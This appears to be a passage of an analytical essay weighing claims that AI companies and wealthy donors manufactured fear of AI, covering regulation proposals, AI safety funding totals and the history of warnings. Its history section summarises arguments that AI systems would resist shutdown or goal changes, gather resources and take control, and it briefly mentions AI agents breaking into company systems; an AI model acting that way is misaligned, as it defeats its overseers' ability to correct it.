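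Several of these critics want AI regulated more strictly. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf, citing Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, wants the agency to hold the companies liable for the harm their products do. Andreessen and Sacks also see regulatory capture, but they want fewer rules.

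### Licences in 2023 and limits in 2026

Critics most often cite a proposal that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He suggested a new agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. A licensing requirement can exclude rivals more effectively than a fixed cost can, because officials can delay or refuse a licence however much money the applicant has. A company already selling a licensed model would profit from any delay in licensing a competitor.

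Altman told the same senators that new rules should not hold back small companies, open-source models or researchers working on a smaller scale. He and two colleagues repeated the point later that month in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which warned against applying standards like those it proposed for superintelligence to technology "far below this bar". AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* summarised the proposal as requiring no licences or audits for AI short of superintelligence. Critics who quote only the call for licences leave out the part of the proposal that would have protected most small developers.

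The newer proposal would limit how capable AI may become. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

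perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)]

A model that gave every word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave every word a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on a model's ability would be a minimum perplexity.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that without shared rules, a cautious company would fall behind. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, and they said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.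 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's record on loss, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the abilities it gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning. Companies could easily game the measure. A limit on it would also push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

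A perplexity limit would be poorly suited to keeping out small rivals, because at first it would restrain only the companies closest to it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Those further behind could keep improving and narrow the gap. The proposal looks more like a cartel, in which competitors agree to hold back so that each can spend less on the race. Cartels tend to fail when outsiders do not join, and Chinese developers of open models are only months behind. The leaders would therefore need governments to bind outsiders too, and the agreement could then become a barrier to everyone else. Whether it did would depend largely on who decided which safeguards were adequate.

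US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so it is an obstacle to such a deal. The companies' wish for an exemption has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they propose a way to structure safety talks. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) opens by telling the companies to stop pretending they need the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Kaplan describes Pachocki's original idea as one each company could adopt on its own. That would raise fewer antitrust problems than a formal agreement but do less to reassure a company that its rivals were holding back.

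### Do the warnings bring regulation or prevent it?

The capture view and the deflection view lead to opposite predictions about regulation. Kayser-Bril argues that the extinction statement of May 2023 helped the companies escape regulation. Andreessen, a few days after it appeared, argued that executives were using the alarm to obtain regulation. If a critic holds both views without saying which rules the companies want and which they fear, no evidence could contradict the theory, because a company's support for a bill would count as evidence of capture and its opposition as evidence of deflection.

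One way to reconcile them is to distinguish between kinds of rules. A company might want licences for future systems, which would burden its rivals, while also wanting to avoid liability for discrimination or fraud today. Warnings of extinction could serve both purposes. If this explanation is right, a company will support rules on advanced models while resisting rules on the products it already sells, which can be tested.

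Critics also say that a weak federal law could displace strict state laws, letting the companies say they had accepted regulation while facing less of it. This fits the deflection view well but the capture view badly. Each additional set of rules brings its own fixed costs, so replacing the state laws with one national rule would help small firms as well as large ones. To keep out rivals, the federal law would have to require something that the leading companies already do and others would find expensive, as Karpf suspects Amodei's proposals would.

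Stoller combines the two views differently. He complains that the people who build AI are asking to decide how society governs them, and that panic about extinction gives them cover. If the companies wrote the standards, they could make them lenient for their own products and demanding for newcomers. But a private standard binds outsiders only if a government adopts it or large customers refuse to buy from anyone who does not meet it.

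The contradiction also shrinks if AI companies and their investors have different interests. Anthropic may want rules that Meta opposes, and investors in start-ups may oppose rules that both companies could afford to comply with. The two views can then each be right about different companies, but neither explains why the industry as a whole would promote fear of its own product.

### Exemptions and the accusers' own interests

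Many proposals exempt small developers, such as the start-up in the table above. In addition to its revenue threshold, California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A training run of that size costs about $140 million if a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A firm that can afford that could probably also afford $10 million for compliance, so the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than such a law does.

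Defenders of the capture view have two good replies. First, a threshold that exempts only firms too small to threaten the leaders does not protect competition among the largest firms, because a new firm would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious rival. Second, a fixed threshold would start to cover much smaller firms as computing became cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the same training run would cost about $17 million after six years. Legislators can raise the threshold, but the leading companies would have no commercial reason to ask them to.

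Exemptions do not fully answer LeCun and Ng either. A small developer may fall below every threshold and still depend on a large open model whose maker is not exempt. Whether a rule discouraging such models would be regulatory capture or prudence depends on how dangerous they are. If anyone could use one to cause a catastrophe, a government would have good reason to restrict it, even though the restriction would enrich companies that sell closed models.

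The accusers also stand to gain or lose from the rules they criticise. Andreessen is a co-founder and general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm (Shin, 2023), and such firms invest in the start-ups he wanted to protect. LeCun worked for Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models and would have suffered from limits on open releases. Ng ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital.

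Yandle's model also fits their side. Investors who profit from light regulation can ally with people who sincerely value open science or fear concentrated power. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper on the theory, concludes that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically between US administrations. Under Trump, protecting start-ups and beating China have been more useful arguments than preventing extinction.

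## The view that wealthy donors built the field

A third group of critics focuses on philanthropists, whereas the deflection and capture views concern what AI companies gain from fear of AI. These critics say that since 2015 a few rich donors, most of them connected with effective altruism, have paid for the research groups, fellowships, student groups, journalists and policy staff who now warn about advanced AI. In their view, what looks like a broad consensus therefore has only a few sources. This is mainly a claim about the field's agenda, though some critics also say that the donors manufactured the public's fear.

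### From a new programme to a billion dollars a year

Campos and Schiff call 2015 a turning point because Elon Musk and other technology donors then gave the field far more money than it had ever received. Open Philanthropy started a programme on risks from AI in 2016 under its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, and quickly became the field's main grantmaker. In the same year, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the effective altruist careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. Donors were by then willing to fund graduates who took its advice.

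Coefficient Giving's funding has accelerated. It had granted $330 million by 2023. It then committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

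AI has also taken a larger share of the organisation's budget. According to an earlier tally quoted by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, AI safety received $336 million of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had given since 2017, or about 12%. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed a little over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. The $351 million for AI was about a third of that. The two tallies may use different definitions of AI safety, but that probably doesn't explain such a large increase.

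Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019. The fund gave about $35 million in 2025, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a much larger sum in cryptocurrency in 2021 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The $665 million it received that year is about twice what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI safety by 2023. This comparison somewhat overstates the institute's influence, because it could have spent only part of the gift by then.

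The FTX Future Fund was another major donor until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. A jury later convicted the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal as an example of the danger of relying on a few wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees affected by the fund's collapse. Longterm Wiki's *University of Maryland — Research on Neural Network Generalization* records one resulting grant, which gave the university $350,000 over three years for research led by Tom Goldstein. Such grants kept projects going but also increased the field's dependence on Open Philanthropy, its largest donor.

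Coefficient supplied about 70% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, according to rough public estimates. Its own giving is rising steeply, but its share may fall to a little over half in 2026 because other funders expect to give far more than before. These include Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

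### From a grant to a Senate office

The donor view is most persuasive where people whom outsiders would assume to be independent of one another share a funder. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises policymakers on AI, started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at CSET, RAND and other influential think tanks. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes the report at length and accuses Open Philanthropy of laundering its money through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places and pays fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

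Donors funded staff who worked close to decisions, though "laundering" is an unfair word for grants that reporters could trace. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found staff funded by Open Philanthropy in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had chosen to help him investigate AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told the reporters that this network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety, and one called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided". This is evidence of access, but demonstrating influence would require a provision that one of these staff members had put into a bill and that the senator would not have wanted otherwise.

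Donors have paid for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, *Time*, the *Guardian* and NBC News and pays their salaries. The *Washington Examiner* article "Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue" traces Tarbell's money to Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another effective altruist fund. It says the fellows then write stories that amplify the donors' concerns.

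Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, publishes a list of its donors. It lists nine grants from Coefficient between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling about $47.8 million. The latest was $22.7 million for general support. The two grants it lists from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2026 total $646,000. Some of Coefficient's money funded a public tracker of data centers and a mathematics benchmark, which are useful to people whatever their views on extinction risk.

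Suppose a Tarbell fellow writes an article about an AI bill. The article quotes a researcher at CSET and reproduces a chart from Epoch, and the senator sponsoring the bill employs a Horizon fellow. A reader would reasonably count four separate people who take the issue seriously, but Coefficient has helped pay for all four positions. This could be industrial selection, with a philanthropist in place of a company. The reader would then learn less about AI from their agreement than from the agreement of four people chosen at random from the same professions.

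### How the field produces its own experts

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), published in *First Monday*, describes how such selection could work without anyone directing it. The paper takes an ethnographic approach, treating the field as a community with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It examines the practices that hold this community together, focusing on four areas: web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

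The four sites reinforce one another. A student who reads a forum may get career advice there and apply for a paid research post. The student's papers then inform forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive, and those forecasts give other students a reason to join. A prize competition lets a donor choose a question and pay for the best answers. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members of this community have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures that its ideas keep reaching public debate.

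This kind of description cannot show what the same people would have believed without the grants. Forums, apprenticeships and prizes also exist in fields that nobody thinks donors created. AI safety is more unusual in that donors funded it before it had the institutions that normally judge competence. Campos and Schiff explain that the subject had no university programmes or credentials, so grantmakers had to choose people without relying on the usual signals of credibility. Grantmakers paid for online courses, forums that published research without formal peer review, and training schemes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months.

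Foundations in older fields can rely on universities to identify good researchers, but in AI safety a grant was often the first sign that a person was worth listening to. Applicants whom the main donor rejected had few other places to seek funding. Some research directions have had no more than a few dozen people working on them, according to Campos and Schiff, so one rejection could end an idea before anyone had tested it.

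Campos and Schiff also describe a shift in the field's opinions that coincided with the new money. The older groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, thought that making AI safe was extremely hard and that its abilities would at some point jump suddenly. After 2015, influence passed to people who expected more gradual progress and thought the problems were more manageable. Campos and Schiff name Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei among them. Christiano and Amodei were then leading safety researchers at OpenAI. This group favoured experiments on existing models and close work with the companies building them.

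This is some of the best evidence that donors affected the agenda, since one of the three men controlled the largest budget. Campos and Schiff write that it "allowed Open Philanthropy to express its strategic preferences and ideology". But Open Philanthropy's money also sustained MIRI and the Oxford institute, so it did not simply withhold money from the other side. Language models were also improving over the same years, which gave researchers something to experiment on. Even a donor with no preference might have funded more experiments and less theory.

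Coefficient Giving has recently become more active in deciding which AI safety projects should exist. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns". A foundation that lists gaps and recruits people to fill them is openly setting an agenda, whereas one that waits for applications can at least claim to follow the field's own judgement.

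### Weiss-Blatt's totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has done the most to add up the donations. Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* gave her first total, half a billion dollars since 2014. She used public data from effective altruist organisations' websites and two databases of donations. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants. She excluded grants for nearer-term concerns such as privacy, fairness and disinformation.

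In October 2026 she published a new map of the donations, *Nearly $3 Billion: Mapping the Money Behind the AI Existential Risk Ecosystem*. Its figures are almost six times as high as her earlier ones.

| Weiss-Blatt's tally | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $500 million | Grants since 2014, without the Future of Life Institute's $665 million |
| A later update | $883 million | The same omission |
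| The two tallies as corrected on X | $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | The $665 million added to each |
| October 2026 | $2.879 billion | Past grants, transfers and projected commitments for 2026 |

The first total was too low by more than half. Weiss-Blatt acknowledged on X that neither of the earlier tallies had included the Future of Life Institute's money. The omitted money also casts doubt on the Techdirt article's claim that Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds. If $665 million from another donor was the remaining tenth, Musk would have had to give roughly $6 billion. The 90% figure may have been right for a single year, but it cannot be right for the institute's total funding.

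The total for October 2026 has the opposite weakness, because it mixes money that recipients have spent with money that donors have only promised. Coefficient accounts for about 71% of it, or $2.04 billion. That figure is plausible, since the $330 million granted by 2023, the commitments for 2024 and 2025, and the $1 billion expected in 2026 add up to $1.85 billion, and the difference may come from policy grants or another choice of categories. On these figures, the $1 billion expected in 2026 makes up about half of Coefficient's share and about a third of the total.

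Critics use the total to explain a consensus that was already visible in 2023, so the relevant sums are the $330 million from Open Philanthropy, a few smaller donors' grants and whatever the Future of Life Institute had spent by then. These sums are still large for a field that had consisted of a few dozen people, and they would support the donor view better than the total does.

Including transfers between funders can also make the total exceed the amount donors gave. Suppose a donor gives a foundation $100 million, the foundation passes $40 million to a smaller fund, and that fund grants $30 million to researchers. Adding up every payment gives $170 million, although only $100 million entered the field and only $30 million has reached researchers. A map of these payments is still useful for showing who is connected to whom.

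Any sum of donations also leaves out what AI companies pay their own safety staff and what governments spend on testing models. Counting both would reduce the philanthropists' share of the field's funding. Readers cannot tell from $2.879 billion alone whether the donors have outspent the people who want AI developed faster.

### From a list of donors to a "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Weiss-Blatt had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a moratorium, and had traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. In November 2025, a month after accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, David Sacks used this research to argue that public distrust of AI was not organic. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed the distrust on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires.

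His conclusion goes well beyond her evidence, which concerns organisations and includes little about public opinion. For most of the period the donors barely tried to reach the public. They spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April, and the experts this spending produced went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Campos and Schiff also describe an elite project with very little popular support, and think it suffered because it lacked the protests and mass membership of the climate movement.

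Safety groups have only recently begun to seek a mass audience. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million. By paying, the group clearly reached an audience it could not attract alone. But this campaign had barely begun when Sacks made his accusation, so it is a poor explanation of the distrust he was complaining about.

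The Trump administration took up the theme more aggressively in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the reaction an online panic, as millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the effective altruism movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous.

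By this stage the charge had little to do with the sources of anyone's funding. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to laws. Effective altruists are an easy target. In a 2024 survey by the movement's own online forum, about 70% leaned left, three quarters were white and the average age was 32. Those figures support a milder criticism, that the community draws its members from a narrow group, but they aren't evidence about whether its members are right about AI.

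The campaign does not seem to have worked. Forlini notes that hostility to AI appeared to grow after the campaign began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donors could claim some credit for introducing the idea, but a movement that had struggled to get 8,000 views needed a great deal of help from events to persuade most of the country in a year.

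In late October, *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. The article appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, who was once the leading donor to MIRI.

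Shared funding alone does not show that groups planned their message in advance. Groups with the same donor and the same opinions often say similar things in the same week, especially after an event such as Coxon's resignation, and advocacy groups of every kind plan campaigns. The most specific evidence of coordination is a grant that Weiss-Blatt (2026) cites in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* to criticize a documentary about AI. The Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk. The donor was paying for a common message and recorded that purpose. Tristan Harris, the center's co-founder, appears prominently in the film, and viewers who took him for a neutral guide would have wanted to know about the grant.

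### Funding a concern and inventing one

The simplest reply to the donor view is that paying people to work on a problem does not create the problem. Malaria, for example, existed long before Coefficient and Good Ventures promised $2 billion for malaria programmes in 2027 and 2028. This money is part of the $4.5 billion they have committed to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, for the three years from 2026 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

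The comparison with malaria control is a better answer to the claim that donors invented the danger than to the claim that they shaped opinion about it. Anyone can count malaria deaths without trusting the people who receive malaria grants, but governments cannot assess the risk of human extinction from AI by counting past cases. They depend heavily on expert judgement, and donors paid to train many of the experts. Concentrated funding is therefore a more serious problem in AI safety than it would be in malaria control.

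The GiveWell commitment is a better answer to the complaint that AI has taken over effective altruism. The psychologist Steven Pinker said in 2023 that the half-billion dollars in Weiss-Blatt's first tally could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria. At that rate, about $5,000 a life, $4.5 billion would save 900,000. In 2026 the organisation expects to give about as much to GiveWell's recommendations as to AI safety, so AI has become one of its two largest causes without displacing the older one. Pinker could still object that the AI money would do more good elsewhere. That objection depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and it would apply equally if the money came from a million small donors.

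Defenders can also point to people whom the donors did not pay. By Weiss-Blatt's account, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, got over 90% of its funds from Open Philanthropy. That money paid for an office and staff to collect signatures, but it did not pay the heads of AI companies who signed, and Campos and Schiff attribute much of the news coverage to those executives' names. Weiss-Blatt also says that many signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, published two months earlier, did not believe in existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. The consensus on extinction was therefore smaller than it looked, but the institute's money had not bought these signatories' opinions.

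Stop AI is a useful case because it holds the most extreme version of AI safety concerns and has almost no money. Its volunteers, based around San Francisco, have barricaded OpenAI's offices to prevent what they believe will be human extinction. Weiss-Blatt contrasts the group with the rest of the field, which she describes as often well funded by Moskovitz and Tallinn. One of Stop AI's founders had been delivering food for a living, so his job evidently did not depend on fearing AI, although he may well have learned that fear from books and forums that the donors supported.

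The FTX Future Fund, a major donor, collapsed in November 2022, and within seven months the risk of extinction from AI was on front pages around the world. The concern evidently did not depend on that donor. But the episode does not show how the field would have fared if donors in general had lost interest, because ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse and Open Philanthropy took over some of the fund's grantees.

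Donors probably also responded to concern about AI as well as encouraging it. Coefficient's spending on AI roughly tripled in 2026, a year in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems and opinion polls showed widespread alarm. That increase is consistent with a donor responding to events or trying to shape them. When Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, there was much less to respond to, and most people had given no thought to the dangers of advanced AI. The case that donors set the agenda is therefore stronger for those early years than for the far larger sums that followed.

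## The view that the concern arose outside the industry: who raised which risks, when, and with whose money

Defenders of AI safety often reply to critics that the industry cannot have invented the concern, because people described the danger of losing control of machines long before anyone sold AI, and no AI company was paying those people. The same reasoning applies to philanthropists, because a donor who started giving in 2005 or 2016 cannot have paid for an article printed in 1960.

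The argument works only if the early writers had roughly the same danger in mind as today's and took no money from firms that stood to gain. A general unease about machines would prove little. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone recount this history from inside the field and call most writing before 2000 extremely speculative. Their chapter appeared in a book edited by scholars at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, but the original texts are public, so anyone can check the dates.

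### Loss of control, from 1863 to 2009

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman running a sheep station in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He applied the theory of evolution to machinery, predicted that machines would succeed humanity as the dominant form of life, and called for people to destroy them all. Butler was at least half joking. His letter shows that the fear is old, but it contains little of the modern argument and does not explain how a machine might come to act against its owners.

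Alan Turing took Butler more seriously. In a 1951 talk in Manchester, he reasoned that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he considered whether people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He offered this as conjecture, and Burden and colleagues point out that in 1950 he had admitted having no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence.

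Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), supplied the part of the argument about goals. In *Science* in 1960, he compared powerful machines to the magic objects in folk tales that grant wishes too literally. He warned that a machine may act too fast for people to interfere once it has started, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel.

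Samuel, who worked for IBM, the leading computer company of the day, replied in the same journal four months later. He denied that a machine could have a will of its own and said that nothing came out of one that people had not put in. The exchange was one of the earliest published about this risk, and the warning Samuel dismissed came from a university professor.

I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, added the idea of self-improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough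 to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good nevertheless opened his article by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Critics find it suspicious that people at OpenAI and Anthropic call AI potentially deadly and continue to build it. Good held a similar position when there was no such product to sell.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew a darker conclusion from Good's idea in 1993, listing the "physical extinction of the human race" among the possible results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected a similar acceleration but welcomed it. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at or beyond the edge of the visionary fringe, though he later helped found the Cambridge centre.

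The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the reasoning more exact. Bostrom included badly programmed superintelligence in a 2002 survey of existential risks and soon afterwards described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine would have reason to turn the whole Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who interfered. Even a more modest goal may not be safe. A machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down can never be completely certain of its count, so it has reason to keep counting with as much equipment as it can acquire.

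In 2008 Omohundro extended the point to systems with almost any goal. He expected them to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to the goal. The main steps of the usual argument for existential risk were therefore in print before the founding of DeepMind, the first of today's leading AI companies.

Most AI researchers were unconvinced. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the field's main scientific society, AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members met in California in February 2009. They were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The panel was thus started by an industry employee, but its conclusions did not amplify the alarm.

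### Present harms, from 1976 to 2018

Warnings about the harm computers do in ordinary use also began in universities. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought of automating therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they became able to. His objection applies to machines that work as intended, so better engineering would not answer it.

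Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave the study of unfair systems much of its vocabulary in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They traced bias to existing social prejudices, to technical limits and shortcuts, and to the use of a system in circumstances its designers had not foreseen. One of their cases was airline booking software that displayed its owners' flights more favourably than competitors' flights.

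Researchers then tested AI products. Latanya Sweeney (2013) searched for more than 2,000 names on two websites that carried ads delivered by Google. On the busier one, a name given mainly to Black babies was 25% more likely than a name given mainly to white babies to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest record. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

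Warnings about loss of control were thus published first, but researchers on present harms had measurements of deployed products when those studying loss of control still had mostly thought experiments. The order of publication is not a reason to prefer either concern. The two were not always separate. In 1949 Wiener wrote to the head of the American car workers' union to warn that automatic factories would put people out of work, and eleven years later he wrote about machines with the wrong purpose.

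### Who employed the authors

The table lists where each author worked at the time, with the closest tie to a company that made computers or AI.

| Year | Author | Employer or source of income | Tie to a computer or AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler | His sheep station | None |
| 1951 | Turing | University of Manchester | Ferranti built the university's computer |
| 1960 | Wiener | MIT | None known |
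| 1965 | Good | Trinity College, Oxford, and a state computing laboratory | None known |
| 1976 | Weizenbaum | MIT | Had worked for General Electric before MIT |
| 1993 | Vinge | San Diego State University | None known |
| 1996 | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Colby College and Princeton University | None known |
| 2002 | Bostrom | Yale University | None known |
| 2008 | Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems | His own small AI company |
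| 2009 | AAAI panel | Mainly universities and company laboratories | Microsoft employed Horvitz |
| 2013 | Sweeney | Harvard University | None known |
| 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru | MIT Media Lab and Microsoft | Microsoft employed Gebru; companies sponsored the Media Lab |

Of the people in the table who warned about loss of control, only Omohundro had an AI business, and his argument would have been an odd way to promote it. Public money was more common than company money in the early history. For example, the US military paid for much of the computing research at MIT in Weizenbaum's time, and he became one of its critics.

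Company money had reached research on present harms by 2018. Microsoft was paying Gebru when she and Buolamwini published error rates for programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii. Her salary did not prevent an embarrassing finding about her employer. Nobody concludes from that salary that Microsoft invented concern about biased software, and the same reasoning should apply to a researcher on loss of control who later took a job at Google.

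### What the Singularity Institute lived on

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called MIRI, complicates this history. According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to accelerate progress towards AI smarter than people. The Atkinses provided the first money. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to it.

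Campos and Schiff date the change to 2005. Until 2006, the institute stated on its tax forms that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky was thus worried about unfriendly AI for years while still hoping to build a friendly one, which may explain why historians disagree about the date.

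Peter Thiel first offered to match other people's gifts to the institute, up to $100,000, at the end of 2005. He had made his fortune from PayPal and an early investment in Facebook, so the money came from technology companies outside AI. In 2007 he funded a $400,000 matching challenge, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*. By the institute's own dates, Yudkowsky had changed his mind at least two years before Thiel's first offer.

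The best source on the institute's finances is an interview by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell. The institute's staff told Karnofsky (2011) that it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, of which $250,000, or 36% to 50%, came from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 and the president $60,000, while some research fellows received only room and board. Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants for 2026, about $1 billion, are roughly 2,000 times what the institute was spending in a year.

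That degree of dependence could well have affected what the institute did, but the interview contains little sign that the concern was invented to serve industry. Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. He doubted that the institute had the right team, and told the staff that the people best placed to judge its arguments seemed mostly to ignore them. The staff were reluctant to publish anything that might help others build AGI, although Karnofsky urged them to prove their ability with commercial products such as speech recognition.

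Jaan Tallinn had become a donor shortly before. The staff said he had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and found none. If so, the argument came before his money. The story comes from people who had just gained a rich supporter, but it fits the dates. Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000 in gifts that winter.

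MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists total donations up to April 2026 of $1,627,000 from Thiel's foundation and $1,631,447 from Tallinn. Thiel's support ended around 2015, so nearly all of his total came in the early period. Open Philanthropy later gave almost ten times as much as either of them. The early money was enough to pay a handful of people to write and, from 2013, to fund mathematical research.

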